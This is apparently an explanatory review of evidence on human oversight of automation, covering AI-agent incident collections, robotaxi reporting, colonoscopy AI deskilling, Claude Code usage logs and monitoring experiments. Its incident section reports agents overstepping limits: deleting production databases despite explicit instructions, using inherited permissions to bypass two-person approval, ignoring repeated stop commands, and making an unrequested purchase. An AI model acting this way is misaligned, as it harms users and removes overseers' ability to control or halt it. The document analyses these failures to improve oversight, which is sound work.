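| During the interaction | Unclear role: people do not know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it is acting | 63 (14%) | 25 (10%) |
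| | Unclear provenance: people cannot tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| | Limited visibility: users cannot see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 19 (4%) | 19 (8%) |
| | Insufficient control: users cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 45 (10%) | 36 (15%) |
| | Boundary violation: the agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
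| When something goes wrong | Undetected failure: nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| | No timely intervention: the failure is visible, but too late for anyone to stop it | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| | Failed intervention or handoff: an attempt to regain control does not work | 25 (6%) | 17 (7%) |
| | No effective repair: people cannot undo or correct the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
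| Over time | Behavioural drift: repeated use shifts the agent's behaviour away from its role or the user's wishes | 43 (9%) | 13 (5%) |
| | Overextended authority: permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| | Unhealthy dependency: users come to rely on the agent for support, judgement or tasks they once managed | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because an incident can have several failure modes. They are easier to compare than the counts, since the collection contains almost twice as many low-autonomy incidents. For example, boundary violations make up the same share of both groups, even though the low-autonomy group has 170 and the other has 91.

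### Oversteps, unnoticed errors and failed stops

A boundary violation can be small. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, to find cheap eggs nearby. It bought a dozen for about $31 and charged them to his card. He had only wanted information, although he had never explicitly told the agent not to buy anything.

In July 2025, a company founder explicitly told a coding agent made by Replit to make no changes, but it deleted the production database, which held the company's live data. Wang and colleagues use this case to illustrate insufficient control. They point out that a prohibition typed into a prompt reaches the agent the same way as any other instruction, so the agent may weigh it against the rest of the task. Withholding permission to delete the database would have been a firmer limit.

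Permissions can fail too. In December 2025, an Amazon engineer assigned the company's Kiro coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent inherited the engineer's elevated access. This let it bypass the two-person approval normally required for production changes. It deleted and recreated the software environment it was working on, which took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The study treats this as overextended authority because Amazon had granted the access for the engineer's own role.

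Failures often go undetected when the output looks normal. Deloitte's A$440,000 report for an Australian government department contained invented academic references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm noticed the errors after publication. At high autonomy, an error can spread through many products before anyone checks for it. An agent from Lovable, whose software builds apps from written requests, wrote a login check that blocked legitimate users and admitted everyone else. More than 170 apps shipped with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records.

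In other cases the person can see the failure but has no time to act. A coding agent made by Cursor was doing routine work for the company PocketOS when it deleted the production database and all the backups stored with it, in about nine seconds. Nobody could be expected to notice, understand and stop this in time. The agent used an access token that PocketOS had obtained to manage web domains, but that also allowed deletion. A token that could not delete the database would have given the kind of automatic protection that Bainbridge wanted for failures this fast.

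High-autonomy incidents account for 54 of the 60 cases of no timely intervention, the most lopsided result apart from dependency. This follows partly from the definitions, because at low autonomy a user normally has to act on the machine's output before it has any consequence, which usually leaves time to intervene. The six exceptions include a phone notification that announced the winner of a darts championship before the final was played. These counts do not measure how often highly autonomous agents act too fast to stop.

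In a failed handoff, by contrast, the person notices the problem in time to limit the damage but cannot take over. Meta's director of AI alignment watched an agent built on OpenClaw start deleting her email. She used her phone to tell it repeatedly to stop, but it kept going. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had deleted more than 200 messages. An Australian telecoms company had a similar problem with a bot that kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. In both cases, people needed a stop control that worked independently of the agent. More attentive supervision would not have helped, because they were already trying to intervene.

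These accounts rely on press coverage and are much less detailed than BEA's reconstruction of flight 447. The agents' own explanations add little. After the deletions, both the Replit and PocketOS agents produced text admitting that they had broken their instructions. Wang and colleagues quote the PocketOS agent's statement, "I violated every principle I was given". But a language model can write a plausible confession without having any reliable record of why it acted, so logs of its commands and permissions would be better evidence.

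The dependency cases require similar caution about motive. In one fatal crash, a Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the driver had his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds of that time, despite six audible warnings. The study attributes this to a habit that formed over months of successful use. That is plausible, since he had used the system regularly and posted videos praising it, but the measurements only show that he relied on it too much during that trip, not why.

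### Testing the conclusions

All 12 failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that reducing an agent's autonomy changes how it fails but not whether it fails. Their evidence does not establish this, because a collection containing only failures can show that a type of failure occurs at both levels, but not whether it occurs equally often. Even if reducing autonomy prevented nine out of ten failures, all 12 modes could still appear among the rest.

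The categories also make the overlap more likely. The researchers developed them from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents and defined them broadly enough to cover both levels. They acknowledge that a collection with more autonomous agents might have led them to different categories.

The incidents also span 2016 to 2026, and those at high autonomy come mostly from the later years, when the systems were more capable. Journalists' interests and the products changed over the same period, so a difference between the two columns of the table could reflect any of these changes. The researchers propose a better test, in which the same model does the same task under different arrangements, such as with and without an approval step.

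Errors that someone caught in time are largely missing from these collections, because the databases collect harm and controversy, and the researchers excluded candidates in which no actual failure or harm occurred. Comparing two products this way can be badly misleading. Suppose one assistant makes 1,000 errors and its users catch 990, while another makes 20 and its users catch none. A complete record of the resulting harm would contain 10 incidents for the first and 20 for the second, so the first would look safer even though it made 50 times as many errors.

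The researchers also estimated how much their search had missed by checking a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records it had not retrieved. They found that 23 of these belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant records, with a plausible range of roughly 150 to 330, so the study probably includes about three-quarters of the relevant incidents in the two databases. All 23 fitted the existing failure modes, which is reassuring but not conclusive. If one in ten of the missed incidents had needed a new category, a sample of 23 would still have had about a 9% chance of containing none of them.

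Many publicly reported incidents are probably in neither database. A comparison of records with "agent" in the title found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with six incidents in both, making 30 different incidents. If the databases had found their cases independently, this overlap would imply a total of about 53 (20 × 16 ÷ 6). The true number is probably higher, because prominent stories tend to reach both databases and increase the overlap. The estimate is based on very few cases and excludes failures that never became public.

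Some incidents may appear in the study twice. The overlap in that sample was six out of 30 incidents, or 20%. A similar overlap among the 979 records retrieved for the main collection would have produced about 160 duplicates, but the researchers found 29. The searches may instead have retrieved different kinds of incident from each database, since one list of product names came from AIAAIC alone.

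Compulsory reporting avoids some of these problems, but a change in the reporting rules can be mistaken for a change in safety. The 2025 version of the order added a damage threshold for minor crashes involving automated driving systems. This excluded many crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated car. NHTSA considered such reports less useful for finding defects, though it accepted that automation can contribute to a crash even when the car is stationary. A fall in reports after June 2025 would therefore not necessarily mean fewer collisions.

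Despite these limits, the collections are useful for choosing what to examine. One well-documented case is enough to show that an agent can inherit an engineer's permissions, or that a stop command sent from a phone can fail. A company can test its own system for the same weakness without knowing how common it is elsewhere.

### What the records leave out

The researchers had to infer the level of autonomy from news stories because neither database has a field for it. They could not make the categories any finer, so incidents where the user approved a plan before the agent started and incidents where the user only saw a summary at the end both count as high autonomy, although only the user who approved the plan could have prevented the failure. Wang and colleagues list five missing fields, each of which would make a different estimate possible.

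| Missing field | What an analyst could estimate with it |
|---|---|
| The agent's level of autonomy | How the mix of reported failures differs between ways of sharing the work |
| The number of actions between the last human input and the harm | How far errors run before causing harm, and how frequent checks would have to be to interrupt them |
| Whether there was a checkpoint | The share of harmful errors that got past a human check, as opposed to never meeting one |
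| Whether anyone could undo the result | The share of failures that cause permanent loss, and which actions most need approval beforehand |
| Who bore the harm | How much of the harm falls on people who never used the agent and had no means of stopping it |

The checkpoint field would be particularly easy to misread as the rate at which human checks miss errors. If 30 out of 100 harmful incidents had passed a human check, the reviewers might have stopped 30 other errors or 30,000, so their catch rate could be 50% or 99.9%. An analyst would need records of the stopped errors to calculate it. A failure rate would also require exposure, which here means the number of tasks the agents carried out. News reports rarely contain either figure, but companies that log their agents' work may have both.

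## What operating records show

An operating record covers a team's activity whether or not anything goes wrong. Airlines store data from every flight, hospitals keep the results of every examination, and robotaxi companies log every trip. Because these records include successes and the total amount of activity, an analyst can calculate how often a team fails and compare periods or team arrangements. But the records seldom include verified outcomes, so it is often unclear which entries were successes.

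### Rates and their uncertainty

A fleet with 100 failures in a million miles has a failure rate of one per 10,000 miles, but another million miles under the same conditions would probably give a slightly different count. If the failures are independent, the count typically varies by about its square root. The approximate 95% range is two square roots either way, or 80 to 120 failures per million miles in this case. Small counts are much less certain and need an exact calculation. Four failures in a million miles are compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 10 per million miles.

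A catch rate can be uncertain even when the record is long, because only the machine's errors count towards it. The earlier catch rate of 75% was based on 40 errors, so its 95% range is about 60% to 86%.

A team's true failure rate can be above zero even if its record shows no failures. If the chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would make a record without failures even less likely. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n for large n. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000.

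Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). US roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

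Injuries are more common, so a fleet needs less driving to establish a rate for them. US drivers had 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, and a fleet could show that it matches this rate by driving about 3.9 million miles without an injury. *Safety performance of the waymo rider-only automated driving system* (Victor, Kusano and colleagues) found no reported injuries in one million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody behind the wheel. The upper bound on the injury rate from that record is 3 per million miles, almost four times the human rate.

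Waymo has since driven much further. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that its cars drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths over that distance, so we could learn little about Waymo's death rate even if its cars had caused none. Serious crashes happen often enough to measure in a large fleet. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's own latest figure, but any such comparison depends on which human drivers and roads it uses.

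The right measure of exposure depends on the type of failure. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. Including those miles would cut the apparent injury rate for passengers almost in half. The rate for pedestrians should include them, because an empty car can hit a pedestrian as easily as an occupied one.

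The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. Trials are not independent when one fault stops a whole fleet at once, and conditions change with a software update or a move to a new city.

### California's disengagement reports

For most of the past decade, the main public operating record of automated driving came from California, which required companies testing automated vehicles to report their mileage and disengagements every year. A disengagement is generally any recorded event in which the system or its human supervisor switches off the automated driving. California's definition covered only failures of the technology and takeovers needed for safety.

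*Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee et al., 2018) analyses reports from 12 manufacturers covering September 2014 to November 2016. The manufacturers' 144 vehicles drove 1,116,605 miles in automated mode, with 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. That is about one disengagement every 210 miles and one accident for every 127 disengagements. The paper attributes 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning system, which had misread the surroundings or made a poor or late decision.

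They also found that drivers took an average of about 0.85 seconds to respond. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reports averages of 0.83 to 0.87 seconds from other studies and quotes the official definition, which measures response time from the moment the vehicle alerts the driver. These were trained test drivers who expected trouble, and the figure excludes the time a driver needs to notice a problem without an alert. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for a driver with an average response time to respond.

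According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the lowest disengagement rate of any company fell from 195 per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) calculated rates over two years of roughly 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles for Waymo and Cruise, 0.2 for Pony AI and 0.6 for Zoox.

The California DMV's notice *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) warns that disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies. A company testing in city traffic will have more disengagements than one on quiet roads, and *Safety Case Templates* points out that the mileage was not broken down by type of road. The disengagement rate can also fall without any improvement in the driving, because drivers come to trust the car or the company changes the point at which the system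 hands over control. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites earlier researchers who found the descriptions of disengagements repetitive and often too thin to reconstruct the event.

Companies also had to decide which takeovers had been necessary for safety. Waymo reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles in 2020. A footnote in Senator Edward Markey's February 2026 letter to the industry contrasts this figure with a news report in which an anonymous former Waymo operator recalled intervening about 30 times a day. The narrow definition may account for much of the gap, since taking over to steer around a double-parked van and save time would not have counted. One operator's recollection isn't enough to show how much of the gap the definition explains.

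### What would have happened otherwise

Even a complete list of interventions would not show how many times the machine failed, because nobody observes what it would have done without them. When the driver intervened, the car may have been about to hit something or about to brake by itself. The intervention may even have created a danger. During the uninterrupted miles, the driver may have missed errors that did no harm because the road happened to be empty.

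Suppose a car makes 10 dangerous errors in 10,000 miles. A cautious driver intervenes 100 times and catches all 10. A relaxed driver in an identical car intervenes 8 times, catches 6 of the errors and misses the other 4, which by luck cause no harm. The relaxed driver's team is clearly more dangerous, even though its disengagement rate is less than a tenth of the cautious driver's.

Engineers can recover some of the missing information by replaying the event in simulation. They take the recorded positions of the car and everything around it, remove the person's intervention, and let the driving software continue. If the simulated car hits something, they count it as a collision that the person probably prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports results from this method for Waymo's driving in Arizona, nearly all of which had a trained operator on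 board. Over 6.1 million miles, 18 collisions and minor contacts happened on the road and another 29 occurred only in simulation.

The result depends on how the simulator fills in events that never took place. If a cyclist swerved because the human driver braked, the engineers must guess what the cyclist would have done had the car kept going. An optimistic guess turns a collision into a near miss. The software must also behave in the simulator as it did on the road, with the same sensor data, but the simulated car soon reaches positions from which no sensor recorded anything. These problems grow with every simulated second. BEA's simulation of flight 447 had a similar limitation.

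One partial check of the simulator is to run it on events in which nobody intervened and compare its predictions with what happened. Waymo's engineers are judging their own company's cars, so outsiders would also need the recordings to repeat the exercise. A replay covers only the events that someone selected, so it can't find errors that the driver and the car both missed.

### Remote help for driverless cars

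A robotaxi is part of a human-machine team even though it has no driver to disengage it. When its software cannot determine with enough confidence how to proceed, the car can send a question to a remote assistant, who answers or suggests a path while the car continues to drive itself. A remote driver, by contrast, operates the vehicle from a distance.

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that end disengagement reporting. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) notes that some provisions take effect later than others. The rules replace disengagements with events that leave less to the driver's judgement:

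| What companies must report | When it counts | Vehicles covered |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | A malfunction stops the system from driving reliably, including cases in which a test driver takes over in response | Testing and deployed |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Testing and deployed |
| Hard braking | The car sheds at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
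| Crashes | As under the federal reporting order | Testing and deployed |
| Miles travelled | All | Testing and deployed |

The old reports left out deployed vehicles. The new ones will include them, so they will cover far more driving, and they will also state how much driving was done. But they may no longer record cases where a test driver takes over from a system that has no fault but is about to make a bad driving decision. The definition of an immobilisation also excludes a car that stops in traffic, waits for remote advice and then drives on.

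A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows how much that could exclude. Traffic lights went out, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Tesla (2026) noted in a filing to the state's utilities regulator that Waymo designed its cars to ask remote staff for confirmation in a blackout. Tesla added that its own cars finished every ride, but it competes with Waymo, and its cars had a person at the wheel using driver assistance.

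Most of the stopped cars eventually completed their trips, so many of the 1,593 stops might not count as immobilisations under the new rules. The stops all had the same cause, so they were not independent failures, and that cause also overloaded the people who were supposed to help. An average rate of stops per mile would not show this, although companies will have to state whether several of their cars were immobilised at once. CPUC, which licenses passenger services, has its own requirements for reporting stoppages, and its *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* made them more detailed. Even so, San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) and the city's emergency services said their records could not fully establish how the stopped cars had affected emergency response.

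Nobody outside the companies knows how often remote staff help. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies during an investigation in early 2026, and all seven declined to answer (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*). Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo, in a reply published with Aurora's, called the figure a trade secret. It also argued that the raw number of requests would mislead, because the car resolves the vast majority of them by itself before anyone answers.

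That argument has some merit, since a request for help, like a disengagement, is not in itself a failure. But it is a reason to publish more detail, such as how many answers changed what the car did. Waymo says that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, which drive over 4 million miles a week. If each exchange took 30 seconds and the assistants never paused, they could answer one question for roughly every three miles driven. They could also be idle for most of their shifts, so we can learn very little from the staffing figures about how much help the cars need. Waymo's crash rates cover the cars and assistants together, so we can't use them to tell how the cars would do alone.

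Remote help can also introduce errors. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. Nobody was hurt. A log that counted answered requests as resolved would record this wrong answer as a success. All seven companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and his staff cite this case against them.

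The senator's staff wondered whether a slow connection or an assistant without a US driving licence was to blame. The NTSB reports that the assistant was in Michigan, so distance is an unlikely explanation. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines, while a complete exchange takes seconds. When an assistant only gives advice, understanding the scene correctly probably matters more than the extra tenth of a second. Delay is more serious in remote driving, which Tesla allows as a last resort at up to 10 mph.

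### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Hospitals usually have better evidence of outcomes than car companies do. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a laboratory can confirm whether a removed growth is an adenoma. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. A fall in the rate among similar patients suggests that doctors are missing more adenomas, although the rate doesn't measure how many they miss.

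*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used such records to examine whether doctors who get used to AI become worse without it. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen. Afterwards, doctors did some examinations with the software and some without, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after.

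| Period | AI used | Examinations | With at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After | No | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After | Yes | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

The rate at which doctors found adenomas without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall. The researchers suggest that doctors came to depend on the software's prompts and searched less carefully without them. This would fit Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use.

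A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the software from the effects of everything else that changed that winter. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment did not account for, or doctors with lower detection rates may have done more of the later examinations. The detection rate in examinations with AI was also below the original 28.4%, although such software usually raises detection. That difference is small enough to be chance, but a change in the patients or the workload that affected all examinations could also explain it.

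Three months is also a short time for an expert to lose a skill. A change in habit, such as waiting for the software to highlight something, could happen faster and might be easier to reverse. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to track doctors at similar centres who never received the software over the same months, or randomly assign doctors access to it and later test all of them without it.

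### How people supervise software agents

Software agents log every command they run and every message they receive, so their makers have unusually detailed records of how people supervise them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzes Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before actions such as changing a file, but users can let it act without asking.

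People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By around 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users, which makes over-reliance a less likely explanation for the increase. (A turn is the stretch of work between one user message and the next.) Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong.

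The agent also worked alone for longer. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Anthropic sells the product and chose what to publish, and outsiders can't check the logs. People who found the agent unreliable may have given up before their 750th session, and those who remain may have trusted it from the start, so comparing new and experienced users doesn't establish that individual users changed. Users who approve every step can also refuse a bad one, so they have less reason to interrupt.

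Most importantly, an interruption does not show whether the agent was wrong. A rise in the interruption rate from 5% to 9% could mean that users had become better at spotting errors, or that the agent was making more errors because users were giving it harder work. The logs do contain some of what Wang and colleagues found missing from news reports, such as the number of actions since the last human input. To calculate catch rates from the logs, someone would have to independently check the agent's work in a random sample of turns, including those that nobody interrupted.

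### Learning from work that goes well

Operating records let organisations study successes in their own right. Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, argues for this in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014). If a system fails one time in 10,000, an organisation that studies only failures ignores the other 9,999 cases. Hollnagel thinks those cases matter because the same behaviour produces both success and failure. Procedures never fit the situation exactly, so people constantly adjust what they do, which usually works and occasionally doesn't. An investigator who sees what looks like an unusual adjustment just before an accident may call it the cause, without knowing that people make the same adjustment every day and that it normally keeps the system running.

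Airlines study ordinary flights through the Line Operations Safety Audit, which researchers at the University of Texas developed with airlines in the 1990s. A trained observer sits in the cockpit and notes the difficulties the crew meets, the errors they make and how they deal with both. The crew must agree to the observation, and the airline cannot use it to discipline them. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) reports that crews made at least one error on about 80% of observed flights and mishandled about a quarter of the errors.

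An audit can supply the total number of errors, which is needed to calculate the share that crews catch. If one pilot enters the wrong altitude into the autopilot and the other corrects it ten seconds later, the flight is uneventful and neither pilot has much reason to file a report. An observer conducting an audit can count both the error and the correction. The observer can also notice that crews have stopped cross-checking each other's entries before this leads to an accident. Pilots may be more careful when someone is watching, so an audit probably underestimates how often they take shortcuts, and the observer can also miss errors.

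Critics doubt that routine success reveals much about rare disasters. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Safety III* (2020) that Hollnagel's account of traditional safety work is a caricature, and that engineers have long studied how systems should work as well as how they fail. Audits are also likely to miss rare events. If a dangerous situation arises once in 100,000 flights, an audit of 500 flights has about a 0.5% chance of including it. Before the loss of flight 447, observers could have watched hundreds of routine Atlantic crossings without learning how pilots respond when the airspeed readings fail at altitude.

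The objection is stronger for failures that require an unusual event than for those that grow out of everyday habits. Uber had videos of its operators doing ordinary work but did not review them, and checking a sample might have revealed phone use before a crash. But records of normal flights can't show how people respond to a fault that almost never occurs, so researchers have to create the fault in a simulator or a laboratory.

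## What experiments on people monitoring machines show

In a typical experiment, a participant supervises a simulated machine while the researchers control how often and when it fails. The researchers record whether the participant responds, how quickly and how well. Because they planned every failure, they know about the ones that both the machine and the participant missed, so they can calculate the catch rate directly. Accident reports and most operating records do not allow this.

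Researchers can also present the same events to people without a machine, or change one feature of the machine and keep everything else the same. The colonoscopy study had no such comparison group.

### Attention to a steady machine

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) asked 40 people to operate a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. In the main task, participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and moved fuel between tanks while automation monitored the gauges. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) appears to describe the first of the 1993 paper's two experiments, with 24 adults.

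Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of four gauges moved away from its normal position. The automation usually detected this and corrected it within four seconds. When it didn't, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. For some participants, the automation detected the same share of these malfunctions throughout, either 14 out of 16 (87.5%) or 9 out of 16 (56.25%). For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The researchers told everyone that the automation was not completely reliable.

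People whose automation varied in reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. Both groups had done equally well by hand at the start, but when the researchers turned the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved without catching up.

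Whether the constant automation was good or poor made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people form an early impression of a machine and stop revising it if its performance never changes. They call the result "complacency", but they measured only what people detected. The group that missed more malfunctions did no better at steering or managing fuel, so it had not put more effort into those tasks instead.

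How well participants monitored the automation also depended on whether they had other tasks. When they had only the gauges to watch, they caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. But organisations often automate a task so that people can do something else. Automation both allows and encourages people to turn their attention elsewhere, which the National Academies committee calls the multitasking effect.

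A team can therefore detect more malfunctions with a less reliable machine. If the automation detects a share r of malfunctions and the person catches a share c of the rest, the team detects r + (1 − r)c. The varying automation detected about 72% on average, so if the person caught 80% of the rest, the team would detect about 94%. A team with the constant 87.5% automation would detect fewer if the person caught less than 55% of the malfunctions the automation missed.

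Designers would not make a safety system erratic on purpose, but they could regularly give the task back to the person. In another experiment in the 1992 report, 24 young adults alternated between ten minutes of manual control and ten minutes with one task automated. Automating one task improved performance on some of the others, though the benefit shrank with practice. Returning to manual control did not cause a lasting drop in performance, but ten minutes may be too short for attention or skill to fade. Participants noticed only a quarter to a half of the small deviations the researchers had introduced into the automated tasks.

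### Missed prompts and wrong instructions

A person monitoring a machine makes an omission error by failing to respond because the machine gave no prompt, and a commission error by following a wrong prompt. Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment on both kinds of error, which she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999.

Eighty students did simulated flying tasks that included watching gauges and reporting when they passed points on a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Over about 67 minutes there were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

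| What the aid did | Events | Average correct with the aid | Average correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | About 6.0 (by subtraction) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with an automated aid missed 41% of the events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, even though the right answer was on the screen. They still did better overall than students without the aid, because it was usually right.

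The aid added about 13 correct responses per 100 events when its prompts were correct, and reduced correct responses by about 52 per 100 when prompts were missing or wrong. If people's behaviour stayed the same, the aid would stop being useful once it failed on about 20% of events. That calculation treats every mistake as equally serious. If the events with failed prompts are the dangerous ones, the aid could do harm at a much lower failure rate.

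Students thought the aid announced events correctly about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so too much faith in it does not explain these errors well. Skitka writes that those who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in her table indicate the opposite. Students who believed that it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Students who felt that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" also made more errors.

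In a second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Having a second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. The second person also had multiplication problems to solve, so the result may not apply to someone whose only job is to watch. Still, it is a reason not to assume that two operators in a test car will catch twice as much as one.

Telling participants that they must verify every instruction did not help either, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each prompt. Teaching them about omission and commission errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six, but did not reduce omissions. Later laboratory work suggests that reminders do so little because only some people follow a wrong instruction without checking everything. Others check but discount the contradictory evidence, or look at it without taking it in, and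 a reminder to check cannot help them.

Professional pilots made the same kind of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flights, the researchers reminded the pilots of five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut down the engine, but afterwards they said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Pilots' accounts of what they would do are therefore weak evidence of what they will do. In a separate study, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of those with paper checklists.

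### Losing track of the situation

Someone who notices a failure may still not know what to do about it. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A person who has lost this awareness because a machine was doing the work is "out of the loop", like Bainbridge's operator who has to act without an up-to-date picture of the plant.

In an influential 1995 experiment, people did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialist rules to reach a decision. The more of the task the system did for them, the less aware they tended to be of the situation. The researchers thought the most likely reason was that people had shifted from working out the answer themselves to passively processing the system's answer. When the system failed, people with poorer awareness took longer to decide.

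Researchers can measure awareness by stopping the simulation without warning and asking participants what is on the screen, what it means and what will happen next. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, did this with 30 students. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a display, and the students had to remove as many as possible before they arrived. There were too many boxes to remove, so the students needed a strategy.

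Kaber and Endsley divided the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They assigned each part to the student, the computer or both, which produced ten arrangements, from fully manual to fully automatic. In some trials they stopped the simulation three times to ask questions. In others they returned all the work to the student for one minute at a time, three times in ten minutes, at random intervals.

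Students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped to carry it out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped to generate options. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a related journal article, explains the interest in sharing tasks between people and machines. Designers had usually given each task entirely to one or the other, and sharing it might keep people involved.

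### How much of the task to automate

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. It distinguished four stages that a machine can take over. In a hospital, for example, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, and deliver it through an automatic pump. The degree of automation counted as higher if the machine covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage.

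Few of the experiments reported effect sizes in a usable form, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each one and calculated Kendall's tau. Tau ranges from −1 to 1, and is positive if performance tends to rise with the degree of automation and negative if it tends to fall.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
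| Workload reported by participants | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

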